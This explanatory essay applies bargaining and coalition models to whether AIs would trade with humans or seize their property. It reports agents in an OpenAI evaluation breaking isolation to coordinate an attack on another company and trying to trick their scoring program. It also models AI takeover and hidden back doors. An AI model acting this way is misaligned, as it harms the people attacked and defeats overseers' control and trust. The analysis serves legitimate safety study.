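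They doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough to prevent war. AIs would submit to human control only if they received more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and humans would prefer controlling AIs to leaving them alone only if they kept more than 3,000. Humans can meet both conditions if they start from the 5,000 in the table. If a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999 to them, they could give up less than 999, and no right of this kind would work. AIs might also expect humans to withdraw the right later, because humans give something up by respecting it.

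Trade makes both sides richer, so each has a reason to continue it. The two sides could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract for an AI to design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each such exchange gives both sides 3. An attack can still bring 5,000, but it ends all future trade, and after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned more than that from trading (5,001).

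This sum gives distant exchanges the same weight as the first one. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more exchanges were necessary, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of exchanges is enough. If each exchange is worth a fraction *δ* of the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3/(1 − *δ*), which is more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. With one exchange a day, trade can be worth more than attacking at discount rates of up to about 24% a year, but with one exchange a year, almost any discounting makes attacking better.

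Trade also has to be safe enough to attempt. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium alongside mutual trade. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Let *V* be the value of continued trade and *q* the chance that the other side attacks. Trading is the better choice when

(1 − *q*)(*V* − 5,000) > 1,000*q*

The chance of an attack must be below about one in a thousand if *V* is 5,001, but only below one half if *V* is 6,000. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights while AIs are still weak. Humans would then be giving up an opportunity to exploit AIs, which would be some evidence that humans intended to keep trading.

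Some experimental evidence suggests that a share in the profits can change how people approach a conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which some Israelis were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, which made them more likely to vote for peace. Because the chance was assigned at random, the result can't be explained by peaceful people choosing to trade. But voting in an election is very different from two powers deciding whether to destroy each other.

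The game treats humanity as a single player, but Portugal's experience suggests that one institution can gain from persecuting a minority even when the country as a whole loses. In an account that Salib and Goldstein quote, the Inquisition went after rich merchants of Jewish descent and used their confiscated assets to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese partners because they could not recover loans from borrowers the Inquisition had imprisoned. The country lost trade while the Inquisition kept the assets, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it. In Olson's terms, the Inquisition behaved like a roving bandit even though the kingdom had a stationary bandit's interest in the merchants.

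Salib and Goldstein also describe cases in which their proposal would fail. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If computer chips limit its work, it may pay humans to maintain its servers, because humans can live without the chips. If energy is the limit, it does better by seizing the power supply and letting humans die, because they compete with it for energy. Trade would also fail with an AI that had no use for human help and was powerful enough to defeat humans with trivial losses. Property rights might help an AI become that powerful, since it could buy computing power and weapons. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight. Humans could also keep the means to cripple chip production in an emergency, so that an AI would lose more by attacking them.

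### How much a stronger agent would pay

Thompson considers an AI that Salib and Goldstein would place outside the reach of law. The AI gives no weight to human welfare, no government can punish it, and it has only one opportunity to take what humans have. But it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet. In the model, humans produce only enough to live on, so there is little to steal, and the AI must pay in advance if it wants more. If buying the zinc is worth 10 to the AI and spending its effort elsewhere is worth 8, it will pay in advance as long as it values zinc delivered later at least 80% as much as zinc delivered now.

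Thompson adapts this model from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, Rocking Our Priors' notes to a podcast interview with Jha, lists a similar threat among the conditions for peace between ethnic groups. The vulnerable group must be able to credibly threaten to stop producing or leave. But in Thompson's model, the threat works only if the AI wants something that humans have yet to make and gains less by robbing people at subsistence than by ignoring them. If it wants the land they live on, refusing to work won't protect them.

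*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats the AI's need for humans as a quantity that can change. Humans receive a share *x* of all resources and the AI gets the rest. With human help, the AI turns each unit of resources into *κ* units of whatever it wants. Without human help, it gets only *θκ*, where *θ* is 0 if the AI depends on humans completely and 1 if it doesn't need them at all. An AI indifferent to human welfare can therefore get *κ*(1 − *x*) by cooperating or *κθ* by keeping everything and working alone. It gains from cooperating only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*.

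The AI's productivity, *κ*, cancels out, so an AI that became a thousand times more productive would be willing to give up the same share as before, provided it still needed humans just as much. The share shrinks as the AI becomes more independent of humans. Mohseni assumes that this independence will grow with capability, as AIs learn to do all human work and robots take over the supply chain for computing. If new tasks for humans kept appearing, the AI might never stop needing humans.

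Mohseni then asks whether trade could keep humans at least as well off as they were before AI. Suppose AI makes resources productive enough for humans to reach their old standard of living with a third of them. A deal that benefits both sides is then possible while *θ* is below two-thirds, as long as that third can also sustain the human work the AI relies on. But humans may not get such a deal. In Mohseni's main example, the AI's bargaining power grows with its independence, and humans fall below their old standard when *θ* is only about 0.34. Across 16,384 combinations of assumptions, a deal that benefited both sides existed in 62% of cases, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts.

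Competition among AIs for human workers could raise the human share, but never above 1 − *θ*. Competition among humans would lower it, because groups that can supply the same thing undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. In economic models that Mohseni cites, once AI can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that could replace the worker.

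This is consistent with Jha's finding that competition among Muslim traders helped keep the peace, because Hindus could switch from one Muslim trader to another but had no substitute for Muslim traders as a group. Competition reduced each trader's profit and gave Hindus a reason to value the trade. A minority may therefore be safer if its members compete with each other, even though they earn less, but only if nobody outside the minority can do the same work.

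Mohseni objects that Salib and Goldstein's contract and property rights sustain trade only while the AI gains more from trading than from breaking the rules. The gains from trade disappear as *θ* approaches 1. Humans would then need some way to make the AI lose by taking from them. If the AI would lose a fraction *γ* of its full output in a breakdown, the most it would give up rises to 1 − *θ* + *γ*. An AI that no longer needs humans will leave them less than *γ*, which corresponds to *c_B* in the bargaining model. As the AI becomes more productive, the same damage is a smaller fraction of its output, so human threats deter it less unless the damage they threaten grows too.

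Thompson and Mohseni both consider AIs that may care nothing for humans, and much of their disagreement is about how useful human work will be. Thompson assumes that seizing everything reduces what the AI can take later. In Mohseni's model, that loss shrinks as the AI becomes independent of humans, until the AI is like the majority whose own settlers can farm the minority's land.

### When the weak side produces nothing of use

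Horses and mules were once essential to American farming and transport. Mohseni notes that the country lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. A horse could still pull a plough, but few farmers had reason to use land and feed to keep one for that. Similarly, the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion, a structure that nearly all complex cells keep, after it acquired another way to do the mitochondrion's essential work.

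Unlike horses, people whose labour nobody wants may still own land, minerals or energy. Salib and Goldstein point out that a stronger side may prefer to buy these things than fight for them if a war would destroy some of them. This reason for peace disappears once the sale is complete. The sellers then have only the payment left, and the buyer may be able to take that back.

If the majority wants neither the minority's work nor its property, it has no reason to rob the minority. Mohseni accepts that an AI might then leave humans alone, and that they need not be worse off than before. They could still suffer from side effects such as pollution. Thompson suggests that humans could pay an indifferent AI to stop causing such harm, and would be willing to pay more as the damage grew. But this would work only if the AI wanted something that humans could offer.

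The minority is in the most danger when the majority has no use for its work but can use its property. In Mohseni's model, this is the case of an indifferent AI with *θ* = 1 and *γ* = 0, which loses something with every unit of resources left to humans, even if the loss is small relative to its wealth. Retired people who live on their savings have little value as workers, yet they usually keep their property, so something other than the value of their labour must protect them.

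## Whether the majority's members fear being next

Retired people keep their savings even though working voters could outvote them and take the money. One likely reason is that the workers expect to retire too. Members of a majority may also leave a minority alone because each fears being left with stronger members who no longer need it, or fears that seizing the minority's property would set a precedent. Either fear contradicts the assumption that the majority acts as one agent.

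### Coalitions that cannot afford to shrink

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models the fear of being left with stronger members. Each member of a society has a fixed amount of power, such as a number of guns, and the society has a fixed prize to divide. Any group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else. The survivors can repeat this among themselves until nobody wants another round. Those who remain form the ruling coalition and divide the prize in proportion to their power. Each member therefore wants to belong to a ruling coalition with as little total power as possible.

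In this model, a ruling coalition must have more than half of the society's power and be self-enforcing, which means that those with the power to overturn it prefer to keep it. A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it both has more than half of the coalition's power and is itself self-enforcing. To apply this definition, one starts with single members, who are always self-enforcing, and works up to larger groups. A pair is self-enforcing only if its members have exactly equal power, because otherwise the stronger can eliminate the weaker. If several coalitions qualify, the one with the least power rules.

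Suppose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could eliminate the third. But if the two weaker members eliminated the strongest, the member with power 4 would then eliminate the member with power 3, so the weakest member refuses to take part. The weaker partner in every other pair has the same reason to refuse. All three stay, and the weakest gets a quarter of the prize.

If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins them, it is stronger than any two of the others combined but weaker than all three together. Anyone who helped it eliminate a rival would soon be at its mercy, so the other three, who can live with each other, eliminate it. With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the other three eliminate the weakest member. The 4, 7 and 10 can live together because the 10 is slightly weaker than the 4 and 7 combined, whereas every trio that includes the 2 has one member strong enough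 to overpower its partners.

Two invented cases show what happens to a member with almost no power. In the first, the members' powers are 1, 100 and 100.5. The two strong members could easily eliminate the weak one, but the stronger of them would then eliminate the other. The weak member is pivotal, meaning its presence decides which coalition holds together, and it keeps about 0.5% of the prize. In the second case, the powers are 1, 100, 120 and 150. The three strong members keep each other in check without the weak one's help, so they eliminate it.

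| Powers | Who stays | Who goes |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | nobody |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | 10 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 | 2 |
| 1, 100, 100.5 (invented) | 1, 100, 100.5 | nobody |
| 1, 100, 120, 150 (invented) | 100, 120, 150 | 1 |

In the model, therefore, pivotal members are safe, and weak members are safe only if they are pivotal. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for any society there is some level of power below which additional members make no difference to who rules. For the two strong members with powers of 100 and 100.5, that level is 0.5, the gap between them. A third member with a power of 0.4 could not stop the stronger of the two from eliminating everyone else.

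A weak member can also lose its protection without becoming any weaker. In one of the paper's examples, five members have powers of 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21. The two strongest join with the weakest to eliminate the members with powers of 10 and 15, because the weakest member has just enough power to keep the 21 from overpowering the 20. If the strongest member's power grows from 21 to 40, the members with powers of 10, 15 and 20 rule together and eliminate both the strongest and the weakest.

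In this model, requiring a larger majority can make the weak less safe. Suppose that members with power 3, 4 and 5 adopt a rule that a group needs more than two-thirds of the power to eliminate anyone. Once 3 was gone, 5 would have only 56% of the remaining power, so 4 would have nothing to fear from it. Together 4 and 5 have 75% of the original total, so they eliminate 3. Under a simple majority rule, that 56% would have been enough for 5 to eliminate 4 next, so 4 had a reason to keep 3.

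*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin 2026) lists the breakdown of a regime's support coalition among the internal threats that dictators face. But the model's predictions for large societies look much too violent. When members are almost equally powerful, a coalition is self-enforcing under majority rule only if its size is one less than a power of two (1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on). The model therefore predicts that out of fifty nearly equal states, thirty-one would eliminate the other nineteen.

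Part of the reason is that the model leaves out production, commitment and reputation. Eliminations don't shrink the prize, either by removing the victims' work or by making the survivors work less out of fear. Members can't commit to sharing the prize except according to power, and they learn nothing about each other from past eliminations. In the case of 3, 4 and 5, the 3 protects the 5 only because it would otherwise be alone with the 4, and it would help eliminate the 5 at once if that danger disappeared. Members also lose almost nothing by carrying out an elimination. If each strong member in the last row of the table lost 0.1% of the prize by eliminating the 1, only the 150 would still gain, and it is too weak to act alone.

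### Alaska and the fear of precedent

Guive Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. In his essay *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, he asks why the other forty-nine American states don't seize Alaska's wealth. Excluding federal property, that wealth is worth roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for each person in the other states. They could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win a war. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason is that everyone would wonder who was next. People who feared for their property would work and invest less, so even those who never lost anything would find less to buy.

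Suppose an American owns property worth *w*, would gain *g* from the seizure, and would face a chance of losing that property that is higher by *q* because of the precedent. The seizure is worth supporting only if *g* > *qw*. Someone who owns $300,000 and would gain $3,000 should oppose it if the chance of losing their property later rises by more than one percentage point, even before counting any damage to the economy. This expected loss is part of *t*, what the majority forgoes by taking, in the inequality behind the simple prediction.

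This calculation does not depend on the victims' usefulness. Salib and Goldstein's argument for AI rights requires AIs to want human labour, but Assadi's could apply to humans who do no work and live on their investments. Assadi would let AIs with lasting goals earn wages and own property while they still work alongside people. The AIs' wealth would then depend on the same rules as human wealth, so they would have a reason to keep those rules after they no longer needed human workers.

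Assadi's main evidence that insecure property rights ruin economies is War Communism, the Bolshevik government's policy in Russia from 1918 until Lenin abandoned it in 1921. The government nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and suppressed private trade. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people.

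Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war, so one cannot attribute all of this to the policy. A more serious problem is that the Bolsheviks took property from almost everyone who had any. Officials were already taking the peasants' grain, so peasants did not have to infer from somebody else's loss that they might be next. War Communism is good evidence that people produce less when their own property is insecure, but it provides little evidence about whether seizing property from only one small, clearly marked group would make everyone else feel insecure. The Portuguese Inquisition's confiscations come closer to such a case, but the foreign merchants they frightened off had lent money to the victims.

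Assadi describes secure property as a focal point, a solution people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. It spares people from working out every night who sleeps in which house. On this view, AIs could respect property without affection for humans or shared values, if they had the same need to coordinate. Assadi points out that respect for property is not innate in humans either. Hunter-gatherers expect a successful hunter to share the kill, and they have ridiculed, ostracised and sometimes killed hunters who refused.

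This example also weakens the case for secure property as the only workable focal point. Bands of hunters took from their most productive members for most of human history. Assadi would reply that no large, complex economy has worked that way, which is true of the human economies we know. But AIs could take what humans own without giving up secure property altogether, because they would only need a different rule about who can own property.

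### Where the precedent would stop

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, argues that AIs could easily find such a rule. An American can imagine being in an Alaskan's position, but an AI that does valuable work is in a very different position from a human who produces nothing. AIs could take property only from those who are not useful, so a useful AI would have no reason to feel threatened.

Assadi replies that useful AIs may not stay useful. Suppose the weakest of three kinds of AI still has some jobs when humans have none. Newer AIs will probably take over those jobs. The weakest AIs will then live on savings from their working years, as humans do, and a rule that lets others rob the useless will apply to them too. Even if scientific progress ended, changes in fashion or in how companies work could put an AI out of a job.

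Assadi's argument holds only if an AI expects to become obsolete soon enough, and if the precedent of seizing human property puts its own property at enough risk. Suppose that seizing human property would add 1% to an AI's wealth, that the AI discounts the future at 5% a year, and that it expects to be obsolete in ten years. If the precedent raises its chance of then losing everything by 50 percentage points, the expected loss is worth about 31% of its wealth today, and it should leave humans alone. If it expects to stay useful for a hundred years, the loss is worth only 0.4%, and it gains by seizing the property. It also gains if it expects to be obsolete in ten years but the precedent raises the risk by only one percentage point. Rapid progress in AI strengthens Assadi's argument because it brings obsolescence closer.

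An AI might avoid obsolescence through upgrades. Assadi asks why humans could not then be upgraded too. Filan answers that engineers can design AIs to be easy to improve, whereas evolution did not design the brain that way. Alternatively, an AI might care about its goals but not its own survival. It could then spend its savings on building a more capable successor with the same goals, instead of living on as a useless owner of property. The AI would have to solve its own alignment problem to do this, but if it could, it would have much less to fear from the precedent than a human worker who expects to grow old.

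Some AIs might be so capable that they never expect to become obsolete. Assadi thinks they would still have to consider the weaker AIs they employ or trade with, who might strike or demand higher pay after seeing humans robbed. Filan imagines that the best AIs make up 60% of the workforce and weaker ones 40%. For illustration, suppose total output is 100 a year and the weaker AIs, who earn 40, demand 5% more pay for the new risk. This would cost the best AIs 2 a year. They would then lose 1 a year by seizing human property that yields 1, but gain 8 a year if it yields 10.

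The best AIs might prefer to get rid of the weaker ones as well. Filan points out that they could run copies of themselves on the computers they captured, an advantage that Americans who conquered Alaska would not have. Assadi replies that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck their own hardware. Some simple, repetitive jobs may also always suit small, cheap AIs, in which case the best AIs would have to replace the ones they had killed with similar ones. The strength of Assadi's reply depends partly on how well the best AIs can protect computers from sabotage, which both regard as an open question.

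### The farmer and the hen

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider an AI that worries that other AIs will regard it as a thief if it steals from humans. They answer that nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn concludes that he steals from people. They argue that AIs could likewise scrupulously respect each other's property while ignoring human claims, and that all of them would probably prefer this to treating slow and stupid primates as the owners of almost everything on Earth.

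This objection is harder for Assadi to answer than Filan's, because it separates the victims from everyone else by a line that nobody on the safe side can cross. A working AI may one day be useless, but it won't become human, and people who eat eggs know they will never be hens. A precedent frightens only those who could end up in the victim's position or who think others might redraw the line to exclude them. After the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokee, Assadi notes, other tribes became less willing to negotiate, while white settlers had little reason to fear for their own farms.

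People do sometimes redraw such boundaries. Assadi gives the example of Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor known for the lines that begin "First they came". Niemöller supported Hitler at first and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. The Nazis defined Jews by descent, while he had thought of being Jewish as a matter of religion. The boundary between humans and AIs might similarly become unclear if there were emulations of human brains, or people who had merged with machines. An AI might then worry which side others would put it on.

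Assadi's main reply to the comparison with animals is that humans cannot make ants or hens understand an offer. If ants could follow instructions and understand wages, people would hire them to clean the inside of pipes. A man selling ice cream on a beach understands little of how Amazon organises its business, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. Assadi infers that the less sophisticated party can keep any rights it can understand, provided both sides grew up in the same legal system.

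Filan objects that many animals understand something like a wish not to be killed, and humans kill them anyway. Assadi answers that animals don't respect such a rule themselves. But as Filan points out, the argument from precedent doesn't depend on reciprocity. It predicts that humans will spare pigs for fear of how stronger beings will one day treat humans. Most people have never considered this, as Assadi says, and AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. Yet people who work on AI risk have considered it, and Filan believes most of them still eat meat. This is a small, informal test. Perhaps few of them believe their diet could influence a future AI, whereas an AI that robbed humans would set an example for other AIs in the same economy.

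The strong also have more reason to take from the weak when the weak own more. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the important decisions, and they expect the human inhabitants to end this arrangement sooner or later. The mice own far more than they could defend, so the humans would gain a great deal by taking it. Assadi expects AIs to earn and invest so much that they will eventually own most property, and by then they would gain little by taking what humans have. Humans would be in more danger before then if AIs were already strong enough to take everything while humans still owned most of it.

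Even if almost every AI decided that a seizure was a mistake, a few might still attempt one. Filan suggests that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of expropriating someone, and that the first seizure would give the others less reason to hold back. With a hundred independent AIs, the chance of at least one seizure would be about 39%. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but suggests that AIs might police each other to protect the system they all rely on. They would have reason to do this only if they saw stealing from humans as a threat to that system, and Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that they would.

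### Three rival rules for AIs to settle on

Assadi accepts that AIs would abandon the existing system if they had a better one to switch to, and considers three alternatives. In one, a single superintelligence owns everything. It would have no other agents to coordinate with, and no other agent would be left to see the seizure and fear that it could be next. Assadi concedes that property rights would give little protection against an AI that could do everything it needed by itself.

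The danger then depends on how likely one AI is to leave all others behind. A common model uses a number *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, AIs that improve themselves can set off an explosion in capability, and if it is below 1, the improvements peter out. Assadi thinks *r* is about equally likely to have been above or below 1 recently. But progress so far has also relied on ever more chips and data, and rapidly improving AIs would not have time to get more of either. Assadi therefore puts the chance of an explosion at only 5–10%.

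In the AXRP interview, Assadi gives a rough personal estimate of a 5–10% risk of extinction or something similarly bad if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Much of the risk that remains with property rights comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated society of AIs, rapidly outgrowing the rest of the economy. Property rights would help less if such rapid growth is more likely than Assadi thinks.

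Another alternative is to limit property rights to agents with superhuman powers of coordination. Assadi again replies with the example of the ice cream seller, whom Amazon does not rob. Assadi also thinks that when a more sophisticated society rationally took everything from a weaker one, as in the British colonisation of Tasmania, the two had usually not shared a legal system before then. If AIs develop gradually and work in the same organisations as people, they will vary widely in their ability to coordinate, and it will be hard to agree on which agents qualify for property rights.

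Filan thinks that leaps in coordination as large as the invention of language may still be to come. Humans might then seem as incapable of taking part as ants do to us. Assadi replies that AIs who had made one leap might expect others to make the next, and would not want to set a precedent that those left behind lose their property. This argument works only while AIs expect further leaps. Something else, such as the threat of a strike, would have to restrain AIs who believed they had made the last one.

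The remaining alternative is to give property rights to all AIs and no humans, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Assadi points out that most of the ways people could divide the world never lead to war, and doubts that AIs would form one camp and humans the other. Mixed alliances of humans and AIs seem just as possible. But if humans denied AIs all rights, they would give AIs a shared grievance and make the division between AIs and humans much more obvious. Assadi cites the Haitian Revolution, after which Jean-Jacques Dessalines, the leader of the victorious former slaves, ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804.

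Giving AIs rights would remove that grievance, but AIs could still easily tell themselves apart from humans. A rule becomes a focal point when everyone expects everyone else to choose it, whether or not it is fair. "AIs only" could become one because it is simple and leaves no AI worse off at first. The existing system has the advantage of already being in place. AIs who had contracts with humans, owned shares in the same companies and used the same courts would find it hard to separate human claims from their own. Assadi's proposal is more convincing as a way to create such ties than as a prediction that AIs will infer their own fate from that of humans. How far the courts could hold powerful AIs to the rules is a legal question.

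### Whether the AIs would act as one

In the case of members with strengths 1, 100 and 100.5, the weak member is safe only because the two strong ones can't trust each other. If they could bind themselves to share the prize, they would eliminate the weak member. Better ways to make binding promises could therefore bring peace among strong AIs but also remove their reason to tolerate humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe several ways AIs might make such promises. The AIs might inspect each other's minds for any intent to cheat, or redesign themselves so that others can easily verify their honesty. Two AIs could jointly build a third that represents both their interests. They could also combine their goals in a single successor or fuse their minds directly, which would avoid wasteful competition. Humans could not take part in such deals because they lack the skill to design a trustworthy mind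 or to notice that someone else's design will cheat them.

Assadi doubts that these methods would end disagreement among AIs. Hidden information and commitment problems could still prevent a bargain, as they do in Fearon's theory of war. Sharing source code would be weaker proof of an AI's intentions than of an ordinary program's, because AIs are neural networks, whose workings are opaque even to themselves. Someone helping to build a joint enforcer, which Assadi calls a treaty bot, could also hide a back door in it that a less sophisticated party might be unable to find.

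Opacity may be a temporary obstacle. Filan thinks researchers already understand artificial networks better than human brains, and AIs would have a strong incentive to improve on their methods. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs might take great trouble to become verifiable because the benefits would be large. But Assadi's argument requires only that some distrust remain. As long as AIs have to predict each other's behaviour from past conduct, they have a reason to care about their reputations.

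AIs would also differ in their ability to verify promises. If humans can't tell an honest enforcer from a rigged one, weaker AIs may be unable to do so with enforcers built by stronger AIs. They would then have good reason to distrust an agreement that protected only those who could check it. This makes them potential allies for humans, though useful ones only if the stronger AIs could not overpower them too.

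Some AI agents have already cooperated on a large scale without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines an evaluation run by OpenAI. During the evaluation, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on another company. Agents assigned each other parts of the work, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest.

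This is weak evidence that AIs with different aims would unite. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that most of the activity involved one internal OpenAI model, while a second model accounted for roughly 5% of it. Many of the agents also shared the aim of tricking the program that scored their work, and some were duplicates with identical tasks. A method that helped one agent would help the others, and none lost anything when another passed. Members of a coalition begin to fear each other when they have to divide a prize, which these agents never had to do.

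The incident suggests that the number of AIs can be a poor guide to the number of independent parties. Acemoglu and colleagues treat a group that has solved its internal cooperation problems as a single member. If the members with powers of 3 and 4 were copies of one AI with the same goals, they would act as one member with a power of 7 and could eliminate the member with a power of 5. A world with millions of AI agents might have only a few members in this sense, or just one if most were copies of a single model.

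A majority with more independent members would not necessarily be safer for humans. Three rival groups of AIs with powers of 100, 120 and 150 would have no use for humans with a power of 1. Two groups with powers of 100 and 100.5 would need them, but only while their powers stayed that close. If the leading group's power rose to 101.5, it could eliminate its rival and humanity together.

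## How law can bind those strong enough to change it

A majority that can pass a law protecting a minority can usually repeal it, and judges who object cannot force it to stop. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, recall that Jean Bodin, Thomas Hobbes and John Austin all thought it incoherent to say that law limits a government. In their view, a written right would last only as long as the people in power chose to respect it. Courts and constitutions do not solve this problem by themselves, because the powerful still need a reason to obey the court or leave the constitution alone. Political economists have looked for that reason in self-enforcing laws, where everyone strong enough to overturn the law is better off keeping it.

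### One ruler and two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models the problem as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first. He can respect both groups, wrong both, or wrong one and give the other a share of the proceeds. The groups then decide separately whether to resist. A group that resists gives up part of its payoff, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. The table lists payoffs to the ruler, A and B, in that order, taken from *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012), which reports an experiment based on the game.

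| Ruler's choice | Nobody resists | Only A resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect both | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Wrong A and pay B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Wrong both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 0, 7, 7 |

When the ruler wrongs A, A loses 6. Half of that is wasted, the ruler keeps 2 and B receives 1. Here the ruler and B together are the majority, and A is the minority.

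If they play only once, nothing protects A. B gets 9 by standing aside and 7 by helping A to defeat the ruler, so it stands aside. A would then lose another unit by resisting alone. The ruler gets 8 this way and only 6 if he respects both groups, so he has no reason to respect both.

Repetition makes a better outcome possible. Suppose each group resists any wrong, whoever the victim is, as long as the other has always done the same. If either group ever fails to resist, the cooperation ends, and the ruler wrongs both of them in every later round. When the ruler wrongs A, B gets 9 now and 2 in each later round if it does nothing, or 7 now and 8 in each later round if it resists. B loses 2 now by resisting and gains 6 in every later round, so it resists if it values a unit in the next round at more than a quarter of a unit now. A ruler who expects this respects both groups, so neither has to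 fight.

The same players can also settle into permanent exploitation. The ruler wrongs A in every round, and the groups resist only if he wrongs both. A cannot win alone. B gets 9 instead of 8, and the ruler gets 8 instead of 6. Greater patience doesn't help A, because B expects its alliance with the ruler to last.

Whether B defends A therefore depends on whether B fears the precedent that abandoning A would set. Suppose B values each round at 0.9 times the one before, and that defending A would secure the peaceful outcome for good. Suppose also that standing aside would lead either to a lasting alliance with the ruler or to the ruin of both groups. Defending A is then the better choice for B only if B thinks the chance of ruin is above about 17%.

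A is also as strong as B in this game, and B cannot stop the ruler without A's help. If B could stop the ruler alone, it could defend itself and still let the ruler rob A. A is protected because it is pivotal, which is also what protects a weak member in the coalition model.

When students played the game for money, rulers usually exploited their subjects. In Cason and Mui's baseline, where players met new partners at random each round and could not communicate, rulers wronged someone in 92.5% of the later rounds. The figure fell to 67.4% when the same three people stayed together for fifty rounds, and to 44.3% when the two subjects could also tell each other privately whether they meant to resist.

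Repeating the game had limited benefit because rulers could also use later rounds to punish resistance. Cason and Mui examined eight-round games in which the ruler kept wronging people for most of the game. In nine of these games, only the group he had paid resisted in the first round, and in eight of the nine he made that group his next victim. When the experimenters hid from the ruler who had resisted, the paid group resisted 30.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% when he could see.

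The paid group's message also mattered much more than the victim's. The two groups resisted together in at most 4% of cases when the paid group had not announced that it would resist, and in 48–70% when both had. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found that free-form messages raised successful joint resistance from 15% to 58%. Another experiment by Cason and Mui found similar rates of wrongdoing and resistance when each player was a group of people making decisions together.

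Students playing for a few dozen dollars cannot show how citizens would face an army. The students also had the advantage of always knowing exactly who had been wronged and by how much, which citizens often do not know.

### What a constitution adds

In real politics, people disagree about which acts are wrong. If a ruler closes group A's newspaper, group B may think that A deserved it, or may doubt that A would do anything if the ruler closed B's. A constitution can act as a focal point by listing in advance the acts that everyone should resist. This gives each group a reason to expect that others will recognise the same violation and respond to it. Although the constitution adds no force of its own, that expectation can move the groups from being exploited by the ruler to protecting each other.

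*Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* argues that the Takings Clause of the United States Constitution served to lower the stakes of politics for property owners and to give them a common signal for resisting seizures. The clause requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, and the property it protected included slaves.

A focal point can therefore stabilise exploitation as well as prevent it. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, conclude that, apart from the issue of slavery, American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800. After the Civil War it became self-enforcing again, for white men. Slaveholders were a powerful minority. For decades a "balance rule" kept the numbers of slave and free states roughly equal, which gave slaveholders a veto in the Senate. According to the *American Civil War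 Project*, this rule had failed by the time Lincoln won in 1860, and eleven of the fifteen slaveholding states then seceded. The constitutional bargain had made concessions to slaveholders, who could break up the country, while the people they enslaved could make no comparable threat.

Even people whom a constitution protects cannot count on it to last. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years. If the risk of failure stayed constant, only one in sixteen would last 64 years. They argue that democracy survives only if every party able to disrupt it, such as a president who has just lost an election, has reason to follow the rules.

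### Enforcers with different ideas of wrong

Groups with divergent values may want to resist different things. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, model this difficulty with two buyers who deal with the same seller. The seller can profit by cheating them, but each buyer has a private idea of what counts as cheating. The seller can bear the loss if one buyer stops buying for a period, but cheating becomes unprofitable if both stop together. The buyers therefore need a public source of judgments, such as a court or the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland, so that each knows when the other will join a boycott.

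Each buyer will enforce the shared rules only if they forbid enough of what that buyer minds, because boycotts are costly and a buyer must sometimes join one when only the other buyer has suffered. Suppose a boycott costs a buyer 5 today and the buyer discounts the future at 10% a year. If the rules will save this buyer 1 a year from next year on, they are worth 10 today, so the buyer joins. If they will save only 0.4 a year, they are worth 4, so the buyer stays out and the other buyer also loses protection, because one boycotter cannot deter the seller.

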